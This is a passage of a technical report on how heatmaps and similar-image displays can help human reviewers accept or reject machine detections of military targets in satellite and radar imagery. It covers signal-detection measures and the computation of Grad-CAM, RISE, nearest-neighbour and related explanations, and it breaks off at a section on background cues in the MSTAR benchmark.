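# Heatmaps and similar-image explanations for checking machine-detected targets in overhead imagery

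## The reviewer's task and how to measure whether an explanation helps

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor images and assigns each a type, such as tank, missile launcher or fighter aircraft. Armed forces use it on overhead imagery, which satellites, aircraft or drones capture with cameras, heat sensors or radar. Each output of the software, called a detection, assigns an object type to a location in the image. The reviewer is the person who accepts or rejects the detection.

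The software can show the reviewer an explanation alongside the detection, and two formats are common for images. A heatmap, or saliency map, is an overlay marking the pixels that most affected the model's output. An example-based explanation shows stored images that the model treats as similar to the one under review. Seeing what a detection rests on might help reviewers catch more of the wrong ones, but a plausible explanation could also make a wrong detection harder to reject. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence, as well as a clear definition of the reviewer's task and of what counts as doing it better.

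### What the software delivers

*Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery*, a survey by El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues (2018) that first appeared in 2013, describes the usual radar ATR system as a chain of stages. A detector scans the whole image and picks out regions of interest, a discriminator discards some of these, and a classifier assigns a type to each region that remains. The detector has to be fast because it processes every pixel, while the classifier can use heavier computation because only a few regions reach it. Neural networks now often combine several of these stages, but the reviewer still receives much the same output: a box or marker on the image, a type label and usually a confidence score.

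How easily a person can check that output depends on the sensor. An ordinary optical satellite records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky, and its pictures look roughly like what an observer overhead would see. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves and builds an image from their reflections, so it works day or night and through cloud. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, call this round-the-clock operation a "game-changing advantage" for military use.

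Radar images are harder to read than photographs. As Spider's Web's *Wojsko będzie widzieć przez chmury* (2026) explains, nobody can just enlarge a radar image and see a tank in it; an analyst has to interpret characteristic shapes, bright points and radar shadows. The bright points come from surfaces that reflect strongly, such as corners and flat plates, and their pattern changes as the vehicle turns relative to the radar. The images also show little detail. MSTAR, the standard public benchmark of radar images of military vehicles, has a resolution of about one foot, so a vehicle seven metres long spans only some 23 resolvable steps. A highlighted bright spot in a radar image therefore means little to a reviewer without radar training, even one who could check a highlighted gun barrel in a photograph.

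Militaries now use automated analysis of such images. The best-documented case is the American Maven Smart System, a targeting platform whose main contractor is the software company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone feeds, and these appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, the models also attach confidence scores to potential detections. Analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and a user can go on to choose a weapon and order the strike from the same screen. CSIS does not mention heatmaps or similar-image displays in its account of the platform.

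In a smaller and more recent example, the Kraków company SATIM announced in November 2026 a contract worth more than 15 million złoty to supply the Polish military with software that analyses radar images automatically. The software will support a system of four radar satellites that the army received in May. Germany has also turned to SATIM, according to Adamowski's *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (2026). The software can direct an analyst to places worth a closer look, but Spider's Web stresses that it can err and that its results need weighing against other information. An exhibitor page for a defence fair, Targi Kielce's *SATIM MONITORING SATELITARNY SPÓŁKA Z OGRANICZONĄ ODPOWIEDZIALNOŚCIĄ* (2025), gives 90 per cent classification accuracy for aircraft but 83 per cent for vehicles, with only nine vehicle classes to choose from. By SATIM's own figures,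 then, the software assigns the wrong type to about one vehicle in six.

In both countries, the reviewer's basic task is to decide whether an object of this type is really at this place. This is hard partly because of the volume of imagery. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. People adopt ATR to get through imagery faster, so an explanation must be useful enough to justify the seconds it takes to read.

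### One launcher, shown two ways

Suppose an optical satellite photographs a forest clearing with a new gravel track leading into it. A long vehicle with a cylinder along its back stands at the edge of the trees. Detection software draws a box around the vehicle and labels it "missile launcher", with a confidence of 0.91.

A heatmap overlays colour on the same photograph. If the cylinder is deep red and the track faintly yellow, the reviewer may conclude that the model responded to the part of the vehicle that matters. If the red lies along the track and the tree line while the vehicle is nearly uncoloured, the reviewer has a reason for suspicion.

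An example-based explanation shows five labelled pictures beside the detection. These are its nearest neighbours, the stored images closest to it in the model's internal feature space. If four show launchers and one shows a fuel tanker, the reviewer can compare the cylinders, the number of axles and the gap behind the cab, and may notice that the tanker is the best match. The reviewer may also notice that all five vehicles stand on gravel among trees, and wonder whether the model matched the backgrounds instead of the vehicles.

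A heatmap marks a location but doesn't explain why it mattered. If the cylinder is red, the model may have responded to its shape, its brightness or the shadow beside it. A row of similar images gives the reviewer a comparison, but the reviewer has to work out which features produced the match. Either display may also misrepresent what the model computed. How well an explanation reflects that computation is called its faithfulness, and a reviewer looking at a screen has no direct way to check it.

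### Judging a detection and judging a model

A reviewer with the launcher on screen has to decide about this vehicle, today. An engineer or a commander may instead need to judge whether the model is sound enough to rely on, and in what terrain. An explanation can be good for one of these tasks and useless for the other, though they are easy to confuse because both use the same displays.

If the heatmaps for fifty launcher detections all highlight gravel tracks, that is strong evidence that the model has learned to recognise tracks, and whoever is responsible for it should send it back for retraining. It is much weaker evidence that any one of the fifty detections is wrong, because real launchers do use gravel tracks and a model can be right for a bad reason. A reviewer who rejects every detection with red on the track will reject real launchers along with the errors. A reviewer can also make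 the opposite mistake of accepting every detection with red on the vehicle. That pattern is reassuring about the model, but the vehicle could still be a tanker.

Evidence that heatmaps help an auditor find flaws in a model does not show that they help a reviewer accept or reject single detections, or vice versa.

In practice the jobs do affect each other. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists a proposed ATR tool for the radar satellite PAZ that would generate reports for an operator to supervise, and describes that supervision as key for retraining the models. If the operator wrongly accepts a detection, it could put an error in the report and then harm the model as a training example.

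### Three sources of error

What an explanation could reveal depends on why the detection is wrong. Three causes matter most here.

A spurious cue, such as the gravel track, is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the object a target. If most launchers in the training pictures stood on gravel, a model can score well by responding to gravel, and will then report a launcher when a timber lorry parks on a gravel track. In the MSTAR radar benchmark, the backgrounds correlate so strongly with the vehicles that recognition rates can stay high even when the target is absent from the scene, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out. In both cases the misleading evidence lies outside the object, so a faithful heatmap can expose it.

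A confuser is a real object of another type that resembles the target, such as the fuel tanker with its long cylinder. The model responds to the vehicle, as it should, but red on a tanker's tank looks much like red on a launcher's canister. The reviewer needs finer detail or a side-by-side comparison that brings out the difference, and the stored images might help more with this than the heatmap.

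A decoy is an object built or placed to be mistaken for a real target, such as an inflatable launcher or a wooden one with metal fittings that give a convincing radar return. As with a confuser, the evidence is on the object itself, but with a decoy someone has chosen that evidence, and a good decoy copies the features that models and reviewers rely on. The heatmap and the similar images can then look just as they would for a real launcher. To reject a decoy, a reviewer may need information that isn't in the image, such as a heat reading or a record of whether the vehicle ever moves.

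These categories can overlap. A decoy on a gravel track may trigger a detection because of the track as well as its shape. The categories are still worth separating, because an explanation that helps reviewers catch errors caused by spurious cues could be useless against decoys, and an experiment with only one kind of error can provide little evidence about the others.

### Why accuracy can hide harm

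Overreliance means accepting machine outputs that are wrong. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian casualties in that war. Underreliance means rejecting outputs that are correct. An explanation can reduce one while increasing the other, and a single accuracy score counts both kinds of error together.

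In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 100 detections, 80 real and 20 wrong, without explanations, and then checks a comparable batch with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Real detections accepted, of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong detections accepted, of 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Accuracy (correct decisions out of 100) | 84 | 85 |
| Wrong detections as a share of all accepted | 10% | 14% |

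Without explanations, the reviewer makes 84 correct decisions, accepting 72 correct detections and rejecting 12 wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer makes 85 correct decisions, accepting 78 correct detections and rejecting 7 wrong ones. By the usual measure, the explanations help a little, but the number of wrong detections the reviewer accepts rises from 8 to 13.

With the explanations, reviewers wrongly rejected six fewer real detections and wrongly accepted five more false ones. Accuracy rose because it gives both kinds of error equal weight. If a false acceptance is more than 1.2 times as bad as a missed launcher, the display did net harm. Many people would put the ratio far higher when a false acceptance may lead to an air strike on a timber lorry, although a commander under missile attack might not.

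Accuracy also depends on what share of the detections are real. Suppose the same reviewer works in an area full of decoys, where only 20 of every 100 detections are real, and accepts real and wrong detections at the same rates as before. Accuracy is now 66 per cent without explanations and about 48 per cent with them. The display looks mildly useful in the first area and very harmful in the second, even though the reviewer behaves the same way in both.

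### Sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person says yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for studying how people catch the errors of AI systems.

Each detection can be thought of as giving the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it is real. Real detections tend to give stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curves' peaks, measured in units of their shared standard deviation. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell real detections from wrong ones. The acceptance threshold, c, is the strength of impression above which the reviewer accepts a detection, measured from the midpoint between the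 peaks.

The detector at the front of an ATR system involves the same trade-off. According to El-Darymli and colleagues, the most common kind of detector flags pixels that are unusually bright compared with their surroundings. Lowering its threshold finds more targets but also raises more false alarms. Separating targets from background more accurately requires a better detector.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the formulas for people who accept or reject machine advice. Let H be the share of correct outputs that the person accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Then

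d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.975) is about 1.96. A negative c means a general leaning towards acceptance.

In the invented example, the reviewer without explanations accepts 72 of 80 real detections and 8 of 20 wrong ones, so H is 0.90 and F is 0.40. The z values are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is −0.51. With explanations, H rises to 0.975 and F to 0.65. The z values are then 1.96 and 0.39, so d′ is about 1.57 and c is −1.17.

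Sensitivity has hardly changed, but the threshold has dropped a lot, and that drop explains nearly all of the change in the reviewer's decisions. A reviewer whose d′ stayed at exactly 1.53, but who became lenient enough to accept 13 of the 20 wrong detections, would accept 77.8 of the 80 real ones. The reviewer with explanations accepted 78, so an instruction to be less strict would have had the same effect as the display.

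By contrast, a display that helps makes it easier for the reviewer to tell wrong detections from real ones. If the reviewer still accepts 72 real detections but only 4 wrong ones, accuracy is 88 per cent and d′ rises to 2.12.

In experiments outside the military, explanations and similar material have affected people and machines less consistently. Berger and colleagues applied the formulas to 16 experimental conditions with explained advice, covering about 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c. Most of those decisions concerned written reviews, and the only pictures were of skin lesions, so the result is a weak guide to overhead imagery. They also calculated their rates only from cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed, so their values are not comparable with those in the example above.

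Explanations can also make a reviewer more likely to reject. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. Each came with an account of the checking, and the study varied how elaborate that account was. The models caught nearly every error throughout, but as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. People looking at satellite pictures may behave quite differently from language models reading text, but the result is a reason not to assume that added detail always makes a reviewer more trusting.

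A test of heatmaps or similar images therefore has to report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong detections separately, and it should compare the results with those for the same detections shown without the explanation. A comparison with people who had no machine detections would mix the effect of the display with the effect of the detection. The test also needs many wrong detections. With only 20, as in the example, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which is much larger than a difference of 0.04 and could hide a useful improvement.

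Even d′ can be misleading if it pools errors of different kinds. Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong detections come from background cues and 10 are decoys, and that without explanations the reviewer accepts 4 of each. With heatmaps, the reviewer accepts 1 background error and 7 decoys, so the total is still 8. If the reviewer also accepts as many real detections as before, accuracy, d′ and c are all unchanged, even though an adversary's decoys, such as inflatable launchers, now fool the reviewer more often.

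## How heatmaps and similar-image displays are computed

The errors a display can expose depend partly on how it is computed. These methods mostly explain convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, or channels. A channel has high values where the image contains a particular pattern, perhaps a straight edge in an early layer or a wheel in a late one. The final layers turn these grids into a score for each object type. Heatmap methods work backwards from the score to places in the image. Similar-image methods search for stored images with nearly the same late-layer values.

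### Heatmaps from gradients

The simplest heatmap shows how much the score would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter. If x is the image and S(x) is the score for "missile launcher", the map is the gradient

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

A value of 2 at some pixel means that brightening it by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.02.

Raw gradient maps are speckled and hard to read. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the gradient itself is unstable. They moved in tiny steps from one photograph to another that a person could not tell apart from it, and the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this with fresh noise and average the n results:

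M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and averaging more than about 50 copies changed little. Smilkov and colleagues had to judge this by eye because the correct map is unknown. They also acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw map might affect the network's output, so a smoother map is not necessarily more faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that averaging makes the map slightly less precise about the image under review. Smoothing also adds some noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes this to copies with pixel values outside the permitted range, and puts the proportion of such noise at up to 12.6 per cent.

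Many programs plot the size of the gradient and ignore its sign, so a bright spot on the map may mark a pixel that would lower the launcher score if it were brighter in the image. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, which can make the map almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile.

Gradients can also miss something important because they measure only small changes. Suppose the score rises with the brightness b of the cylinder until b reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If the cylinder in the picture has a brightness of 3, the gradient is zero, although blacking out the cylinder would wipe out the score. A method called integrated gradients handles this by starting from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image:

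IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 afterwards, so the result is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the whole score.

The black baseline is a problem for radar images. Almost no signal returns from a vehicle's radar shadow, so its pixels are nearly black. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then close to zero, and the shadow stays dark on the heatmap however much the network depends on it. For this reason, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), who applied nine heatmap methods to radar images of military vehicles in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, urge care with claims about shadows. Methods that black out part of the image have the same problem, because blacking out a shadow changes almost nothing.

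### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the channels of a late layer instead of on the pixels. These channels respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as object parts, and still keep a rough record of position. The method first gives each channel Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the score y over the Z cells of that channel:

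αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted channels and sets any negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Take a network with only two channels, each a grid of two rows and two columns. The first is [[1, 0], [0, 0]] with a weight of 0.5, and the second is [[0, 0], [0, 2]] with a weight of 1. Half of the first plus the whole of the second gives

L = [[0.5, 0], [0, 2]]

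The bottom-right cell has four times the value of the top-left one. The software stretches this small grid to the size of the photograph, blending the values between cells, and overlays it in colour.

We can add a third channel, [[0, 3], [0, 0]], which responds to the hoses and valves of a fuel tanker and has a weight of −1 for "launcher". The top-right total is then −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other object types in the picture, and their maps located objects less well when negative values were kept. But for a reviewer trying to reject a wrong detection, the hoses are the most useful thing in the image, and on the heatmap they look the same as empty ground. Computing a second map for "fuel tanker" is one way to show them, since Grad-CAM works for any label the network can score.

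Averaging the gradients can also put colour in the wrong place. Suppose the first channel's weight of 0.5 came from the gradients [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. The score then depends on this channel only in the top-right cell, where the channel is zero. Grad-CAM nevertheless colours the top-left cell, because the averaging has discarded the position of the gradient. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each cell by its own gradient before adding up:

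L = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aₖ) ⊙ Aₖ, where ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication

If the second channel's gradient is 1 in every cell, HiResCAM gives [[0, 0], [0, 2]], and the false patch in the top left disappears. Draelos and Carin prove that for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional one, the cells of a HiResCAM map add up to the score, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, and in their tests on everyday photographs it often produced larger, rounder patches. The two methods give the same map when the network averages each channel over the whole image just before the final layer, as many common classifiers do.

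### Covering parts of the image

A third family of methods hides part of the picture and records what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and noted the probability of the correct label at each position. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives the procedure as a short algorithm. If p is the original score and pₘ is the score with mask m in place, each covered pixel gains

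1 − pₘ/p

and the program sums these values over all the masks. In the launcher example, p is 0.91. If covering the cylinder lowers the score to 0.35, its pixels gain 0.62. If covering a stretch of track lowers it only to 0.80, the track gains 0.12.

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the model's top label at each position of the square. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the top label became "tennis ball". A reviewer could use such a map to see that the label changes to "fuel tanker" when the square hides one end of the cylinder, which an ordinary heatmap would not show.

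The size of the square affects the answer. A small one may leave enough of the cylinder visible for the score to hold up, while a large one hides the vehicle and the track together. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid fixing a single shape by using many random masks, each of which hides some areas and leaves others visible. The importance of a pixel λ is roughly the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

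importance(λ) ≈ Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ) / (N × E[M])

Here f is the model, I is the image, Mᵢ is one of N masks, and E[M] is the average share of the image left visible. Suppose the image has only two regions, a vehicle and the background, and the score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the vehicle, 0.2 with only the background and 0.1 with neither. The average score is 0.85 when the vehicle is visible and 0.55 when the background is, so the vehicle is rated more important. RISE makes its masks by enlarging coarse random grids with soft edges. According to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, the soft edges make the maps smoother.

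RISE needs a single score to track, whereas a detector produces many candidate boxes, and these shift when part of the image disappears. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, therefore measure how well the original detection survives each mask. Their method, D-RISE, compares the original box t with every candidate box j in the masked image:

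s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second factor compares their class probabilities, and the third, Oⱼ, is the detector's confidence that box j contains any object. The match score is the product of the three factors, so a single low value is enough to bring it down. The highest score among the boxes becomes the weight of the mask. If hiding the track leaves a best-matching box with values of 0.9, 0.98 and 0.9, the weight is 0.79. If hiding the cab leaves one with 0.5, 0.98 and 0.6, the weight is 0.29.

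D-RISE needs no access to the inside of the model, so a buyer could use it on a supplier's sealed software. It can also explain a box that a person has drawn around a vehicle the detector missed. But it is slow, because it runs the detector once for each mask, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward one. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image with one common detector and 170 seconds with another, on a graphics processor of that period. Those runs cover all the detections in the image, and newer hardware is faster, but thousands of runs per image are still a lot for software that people buy to save time.

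### Small vehicles on coarse grids

Researchers developed most of these methods on everyday photographs, in which the object often fills much of the frame. Vehicles in overhead imagery can be smaller than a single cell of the heatmap.

ResNet-50, a common classifier, takes an image 224 pixels wide, and its final channels have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. At 0.3 metres per pixel, about the finest detail that commercial satellites offer, that square is 9.6 metres wide on the ground. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is 15 pixels long and fills about 9 per cent of the square, and the rest is gravel, grass or trees.

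Stretching the heatmap to full image size turns one hot cell into a blurred patch up to 64 pixels across, or 19 metres of ground, without restoring the missing detail. The patch covers the car, the track and the verge, so the map cannot show whether the model relied on the car or on a spurious cue beside it.

Enlarging the picture around the detection helps if the network can handle objects at that scale. At four times the size, the car is 60 pixels long and spans nearly two cells. Software can also take the map from an earlier layer with a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that this made Grad-CAM much worse at telling object types apart.

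Detectors built for small objects use finer grids. Ben Hassine (2025) adapted HiResCAM to the YOLOv11 detector in *Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, a graduation project with the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The project used aerial photographs at 5 to 45 centimetres per pixel, cut into tiles 640 pixels wide. The detector lays three grids over each tile, with 80, 40 and 20 cells to a side, and proposes one box per cell, or 8,400 in all. Cells in the finest grid are 8 pixels wide, so a 15-pixel car spans about two of them.

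The confidence score of each box, however, comes from a single cell of its grid, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere else. Averaging such a gradient over thousands of cells leaves Grad-CAM with almost nothing to work with. HiResCAM keeps the right cell but produces only a small blob in the middle of the box. Even the blob is misleading, because the value in a cell depends on a much wider part of the photograph, known as its receptive field. Ben Hassine's version maps that field directly:

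1. Compute HiResCAM on the detector's grid. Usually only one to five cells are above or below zero, and each has a weight w.
2. For each of these cells, compute the gradient of its activation with respect to every pixel of the input image. Combine the three colour values at each pixel into one strength, √(R² + G² + B²), then blur the result and scale it to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each of these pixel maps by the weight w of its cell and add them up.
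4. Repeat for every candidate box whose IoU with the chosen one is above 0.45, and average the maps, giving more confident boxes more weight.

The new method produces a map at the photograph's full resolution with a small fraction of the computation D-RISE needs. Ben Hassine tested the map's faithfulness by restoring pixels to a blurred image, most important first, and by blacking them out in the same order. If the map is good, the detector's confidence should rise quickly as pixels are restored and fall sharply as they are blacked out. The new method scored 0.868, 0.857 and 0.589 on three test images, against 0.865, 0.865 and 0.393 for D-RISE (higher is better), but three images are too few to rank the methods.

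The second step also has a weakness, because it finds the pixels that affect the cell's activation whether or not that activation raised the launcher score. When only one cell has any weight, the weight changes the brightness of the map but not its shape. The map then shows what the cell responds to, which may include things that did not affect this detection.

Ben Hassine's project also illustrates a problem with colours that affects every method here. Programs usually rescale the finished map so that its lowest value is blue and its highest red:

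(X − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

Every map has a red area, even if no part of the image mattered much. A map with raw values from 0 to 0.02 can look exactly like one with values from 0 to 0.8. Blue is also ambiguous. In the D-RISE maps for confident detections, dark blue marked the areas that contributed least, but in the maps for weak detections it marked areas that lowered the score, and irrelevant background was green. A reviewer who has learned that blue means "unimportant" would misread the maps for weak detections.

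### Finding similar images

Example displays start by turning each image into a list of numbers. With ResNet-50, the software usually averages each of the 2,048 channels in the last convolutional layer over its 49 cells, which gives a list of 2,048 numbers called a feature vector. It does this for the new image and for every stored one, then looks for the shortest distances. The ordinary straight-line distance between vectors q and g is

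d(q, g) = √Σᵢ (qᵢ − gᵢ)²

Some systems use the cosine distance, 1 − q·g/(‖q‖ ‖g‖), which compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths.

Averaging over all 49 cells gives the background a lot of weight. If a small vehicle sits inside one cell, the other 48 describe its surroundings, and the nearest stored images may be those with similar trees and gravel. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, give the example of an ibex, a wild goat, against a cloudy blue sky. The nearest images were of parachutes, also against cloudy skies, and the classifier that relied on them labelled the ibex a parachute. This is a reason to crop overhead images tightly around the detection before searching, although a tight crop removes context that the reviewer may want to compare.

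The next choice is which stored images the software may show. Suppose each image has only two features, and the vehicle under review is at (4, 4). The classifier calls everything whose second feature is above 3.5 a launcher, so this vehicle narrowly becomes one. The store holds six images:

| Stored image | Label | Features | Distance from (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | launcher | (4, 7) | 3.0 |
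| B | launcher | (8, 7) | 5.0 |
| C | launcher | (4, 10) | 6.0 |
| D | fuel tanker | (5, 3) | 1.4 |
| E | fuel tanker | (4, 2) | 2.0 |
| F | timber lorry | (0, 1) | 5.0 |

A search of the whole store for the three nearest images returns D, E and A, which are two tankers and a launcher, so the reviewer has good reason to look again.

A search within the predicted class returns A, B and C. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used this rule in a test with everyday photographs and images of dogs, showing the three nearest training images with the predicted label. The rule discards every image with another label before measuring distances, so if the prediction is wrong, the search cannot return images labelled with the true class, however close they are. Showing ten images instead of three would only add more launchers. The reviewer can still notice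 that none of them matches well, but has no better match to compare them with.

The third rule takes the nearest image from each of the most likely classes. Here it returns A, D and F, which show a launcher, a tanker and a lorry. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *PCNN* after finding that images from the predicted class often look deceptively like the one under review. They report that it reduced overreliance among lay users judging birds. The rule depends on the true class being among the likely ones. In their study, the top ten guesses of one bird classifier included the right species 98.6 per cent of the time, but a display of three or five would include it less often. The rule also shows images from other classes when the detection is correct, which could lead a reviewer to reject real launchers.

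No retrieval rule can return images of an object type that is missing from the store. If nobody has collected and labelled pictures of inflatable launchers, the nearest matches to an inflatable launcher will probably be images of real launchers.

Faithfulness is a concern for neighbours as much as for heatmaps. In the example, the classifier applied a threshold of 3.5 and never compared the vehicle with images A to F. A classifier can instead base its label on the neighbours. The one built by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen finds the 20 nearest training images and adopts their most common label. It was 74.8 per cent accurate on everyday photographs, slightly below the 76.1 per cent of the ordinary network with the same features. Even then, the display can leave out the competing labels. If 8 of the 20 images are launchers, 7 are tankers and 5 are lorries, the label is "launcher", and this classifier's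 display would show five launchers, with only a confidence score of 40 per cent to indicate the close vote.

### Influential images and learned prototypes

Stored images can also be ranked by their effect on training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if one training image had been absent. Retraining the model without each image in turn would take far too long, so they estimate the answer. The loss L is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the right label. For a training image z and a new image t, the influence is

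I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss on one of the two images changes with the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Removing z from n training images changes the loss on t by about −I/n. For example, with a single parameter, gradients of 2 and 3, a curvature of 6 and 1,000 training images, I is −1. Removing z would then raise the loss on t by 0.001, so z had supported the label.

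This ranking can differ a lot from a ranking by distance. Training images that the model fits poorly have more influence, because their gradients are large. An image with the same label can count against the prediction, as Koh and Liang found with handwritten sevens that the model treated as very different from each other. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. This is untrue of large networks, although the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple digit classifier.

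Calculating the loss on t requires a label, but in target review the reviewer is still trying to establish the right one. The software can use the predicted label and show the training images that contributed most to it. This could help an engineer find mislabelled training images, but it may help a reviewer less, since an influential image need not look anything like the vehicle on the screen.

Learned prototypes make the comparison part of the model. During training, the network forms a limited set of reference features, often representing parts of objects. It scores a new image by how closely the image's patches match these prototypes, and the display shows the best matches. Because the score comes from these matches, they reflect the model's computation more closely than neighbours found afterwards do. However, the supplier has to build the model this way from the start. The displays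 can also be too crowded to use easily. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen cite evidence that people struggle with ten or more images, as in displays from the prototype network ProtoPNet.

### Marking what two images share

A similarity-based saliency map combines the two formats by drawing a heatmap on a retrieved image. Vasu, Hu and colleagues, in *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, developed theirs for people searching a photograph collection. The program slides a square block over the retrieved image A and measures how much farther A moves from the query image Q in feature space. If f gives the feature vector and A ⊙ m is the retrieved image with block m covered, then

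D = ‖f(Q) − f(A)‖

D′ = ‖f(Q) − f(A ⊙ m)‖

K = max(D′ − D, 0)

The value at each pixel is the average of K over all the blocks that covered it. In the launcher example, the nearest tanker is at a distance of 1.4. If covering its tank increases the distance to 3.4, the tank receives a value of 2.0. If covering the gravel increases it to 1.5, the gravel receives 0.1. The reviewer can then see that the match depends mainly on the tank.

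If covering the tanker's cab reduces the distance to 1.0, the cab is a part where the two vehicles differ. The formula turns the change of −0.4 into zero, so the cab looks as unimportant as the grass around it. Discarding negative values makes sense for someone searching for more pictures of the same thing. For a reviewer trying to tell a launcher from a tanker, the differences matter at least as much as the similarities, and a second map of the negative values would show them.

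The software by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen takes the 50 images nearest to the new one, matches patches between each of them and the new image, and ranks them again by their five best-matching pairs of patches. The display marks those pairs, so the reviewer can see, for example, that a horn matched a horn. For the ibex, this ranking relied mostly on the animal and did not use the sky, and the label was correct.

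### What the sums discard

Because of how heatmaps are computed, they cannot identify what mattered at the places they mark. Grad-CAM, for example, adds its channels together. The 2 in the bottom-right cell of the earlier example came from one channel, but it could also have come from two channels contributing 1 each, even if one responded to cylinders and the other to gravel. Covering methods have a similar limit, because a square over the cylinder removes its shape, brightness and texture together. Separating their effects would require changing one at a time, for instance by darkening the cylinder without altering its outline.

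Distances lose information in the same way. Suppose that in the table of stored images the first feature measures the length of the cylinder and the second the amount of gravel. Launcher A, at (4, 7), has a cylinder of the right length but more gravel around it. An image at (7, 4) would have the right amount of gravel but a longer cylinder. Both are at a distance of 3, so the software would rank them as equally similar. The classifier in that example sorted vehicles by the second feature, the amount of gravel. The distances do not show this, although a reviewer who compared the pictures closely might notice it.

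## Tests on the models: background cues in radar and aerial recognition

An engineer can blank out the vehicles in an image and count how often the model still identifies them correctly. This tests whether the model relies on the background without showing anyone a heatmap. Researchers have run such tests on radar images for about twenty years, and models have often done far better than chance with no vehicle in view.

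### Naming vehicles that are not in the picture

The best-known case is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a benchmark of radar images of military vehicles. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, collected the images from the air in the 1990s. The usual test uses ten vehicle types, with training images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test images at 15 degrees. Networks now score about 99 per cent on it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

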